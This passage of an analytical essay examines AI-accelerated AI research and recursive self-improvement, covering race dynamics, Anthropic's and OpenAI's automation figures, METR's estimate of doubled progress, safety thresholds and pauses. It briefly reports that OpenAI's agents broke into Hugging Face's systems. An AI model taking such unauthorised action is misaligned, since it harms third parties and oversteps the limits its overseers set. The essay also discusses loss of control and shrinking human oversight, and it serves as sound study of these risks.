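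In this model every team races and the first to finish takes everything. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) question whether a real race between the United States and China would be worth winning. They argue that a country that races may lose, may provoke a war with a rival that fears falling behind, or may lose control of the AI it builds. They also cite analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived. In the example, each of these possibilities reduces the lone developer's payoff of 4, perhaps by enough to make mutual restraint stable.

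Developers and governments act on their beliefs about the race, which may be wrong. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence, but a US congressional commission recommended in 2024 that the government fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to get there first. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so a country could easily overestimate its rival. If the United States raced because it wrongly believed China was racing, China could start racing in response.

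### What developers have AI doing

Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and in the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Bottlenecks like those Thorstad describes support the warning. They came up in a discussion of an analysis by METR's Kwa, which some of his colleagues dispute. If coding used to take half of an engineer's time, even instantaneous coding could at most double how many projects the engineer finishes. An eightfold increase would be possible only if coding used to take at least seven-eighths of the time. Engineers probably now produce more code for each useful result, including fixes that nobody used to bother with.

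Anthropic's other evidence is more informative about research. Whenever it releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the comparison between models is more meaningful than the 52-fold speedup itself.

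That test has a fixed goal and measures success by time. Choosing what to do next is harder. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, then asked models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64 per cent of cases. But when Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time, so they don't yet match a good researcher's judgment.

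In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's work on new models (ABC News, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026). "Leading" means that Claude can do most of a task from start to finish, given a general instruction and human supervision.

OpenAI said the same month that it had its research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June 2026, OpenAI's research agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of research *output*, but OpenAI measured running time, and an agent can run for a day without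 producing anything useful.

The agents still need a lot of help. More than half of their successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning is a minimal share of their work. People set the research priorities, judge the results and decide which systems to scale up. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but it notes that it has much more compute than in 2025, so AI agents may not be the main reason.

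OpenAI's researchers also differ widely in how much compute their agents use. The median researcher uses more than $600 worth a day at public prices, and the top tenth use more than $7,000 worth. If the typical researcher learned to work like the heaviest users, the company's demand for compute would rise several times over without any new research goal.

Other developers have similar ambitions. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that at his company xAI, "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop" as models improve. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the analyst Michael Spencer, who observed that the latest huge rounds of first-stage funding went to start-ups focused on AI self-improvement. These investments show what investors hope for, but they are little evidence that the method works.

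Companies have a reason to exaggerate their progress in using AI to build better AI. When Anthropic published its account, the company was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Fortune (2026). Wharton professor Ethan Mollick detected "some marketing" in the account, along with many sincere beliefs. But even an exaggerated account is good evidence of what a company is trying to do, and the objection holds only if nobody is trying to build better AI this way.

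### How much faster progress has become

Staff from METR, an outside evaluator, spent more than eleven weeks with Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen people and studying internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details.

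Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one index. Since October 2025, its models' scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer reduces the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

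METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If progress has doubled in speed, AI would account for an increase of 80 per cent over the old rate, and everything else for 20 per cent. This is the most direct evidence so far that AI is helping to improve AI faster, but it is also the least certain part of the estimate, because Anthropic had more compute at the same time and METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

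Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable precaution for a company in a race, but it leaves rivals and governments with less evidence for judging whether Anthropic would hold back.

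Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. He says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation goes well beyond the evidence, because one observed doubling in research speed is not enough to establish whether research will keep accelerating or continue at the new speed. It will accelerate further only if each gain outweighs the growing difficulty of the next.

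Anthropic has become less cautious about the figure. In August 2026, it said in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that, in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version.

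The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models carried little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in an amended share-sale filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, and said that its current models alone would not have been enough. This forecast suggests that Anthropic expects to keep wanting better AI.

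### What has made developers slow down

OpenAI has shown that a developer can stop at least part of this work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold. OpenAI expected its new safeguards to increase the compute needed for parts of its training by an average of 20 per cent.

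The pause was a real but limited sacrifice, because other research continued and OpenAI began releasing Astra within weeks. When OpenAI restricted Astra again in August, most of the freed compute went to other models. OpenAI concludes that any discussion of slowing AI should consider where the freed compute will go. A rule that limits one kind of training might leave total AI development almost unchanged.

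Pachocki believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. Yet he also says the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI. Kahn calls this argument circular. It may be sound up to a point, since defenders do need better AI once attackers have it. But that need has no natural end, because every advance in defence can also give attackers something to copy.

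Anthropic's position resembles that of a developer in the second version of the two-developer example. It expects it would slow down or pause if its leading rivals did the same and it could check that they had. It thinks a pause by one company would only change who was in the lead. Fortune reports that Anthropic urged an industry-wide pause, but Anthropic's own wording is more conditional.

A company that promises to stop if everyone else does is setting a condition that is difficult to meet. Several well-funded companies in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to check on the others. Anthropic points out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Past arms-control treaties solved similar problems, but the necessary trust and inspection systems took decades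 to build. Until similar systems exist for AI, the promise commits a company to very little.

Anthropic has since made clear in a filing to investors that it will not slow down without an agreement, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He summarises its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Investors now have a financial interest in the outcome too. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit. This duty lets its directors put safety before profit, but does not force them to stop pursuing self-improvement.

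A lack of money could limit the race even if no developer chose to limit it. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at that rate. The company can afford them only if it keeps growing very quickly, which depends on customers finding enough use for its models. The strongest part of the objection is that if finite human needs don't produce enough revenue, developers will run out of funding for the race, however much each wants to win.

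Physical limits might take effect sooner. Anthropic acknowledges that developing more advanced AI may take more energy and compute than now exist, and that chip factories and electricity grids may not expand fast enough. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important constraint as AI removes other obstacles to research. These limits would slow every developer, but scarcity also makes the available compute more valuable and would probably not lead anyone to want less.

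The law does little to restrict self-improvement directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't cap compute or prohibit automating AI research. OpenAI thinks the law should at least require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Pachocki wants governments or outside auditors to enforce safety standards that companies must meet before continuing. In the two-developer example, such enforcement could work even between companies that don't trust each other, since a large enough penalty would make continuing alone worse than holding back. A national law would not have this effect in a race between countries.

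### The next step and the one after it

No major developer has asked for infinite improvement. OpenAI explicitly says that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily a goal worth pursuing, and admits that it does not know how to get all the way there safely. Its targets look more like a series of finite goals, first an AI research intern and then an AI researcher.

A researcher's job is to keep finding improvements, unlike a request to cut training costs by a fifth, which is complete once the cost has fallen by that much. OpenAI says it wants the system to enable "iterative improvements" under human supervision, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not specify in their accounts what level of ability would be enough. Both companies say they might stop for safety's sake, but that reason to interrupt the process would no longer apply once they believed they had solved the safety problem.

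Developers are seeking to improve AI without a planned stopping point. For now, people still have to direct each major step by choosing the problems and deciding which models to train. If a company lost interest or ran out of money, its work would stop.

In the most automated future that Anthropic describes, AI systems design their own successors, the available compute determines the pace of progress, and people mainly check the results. One broad instruction could then start a long series of improvements, which people would have to intervene to end. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent.
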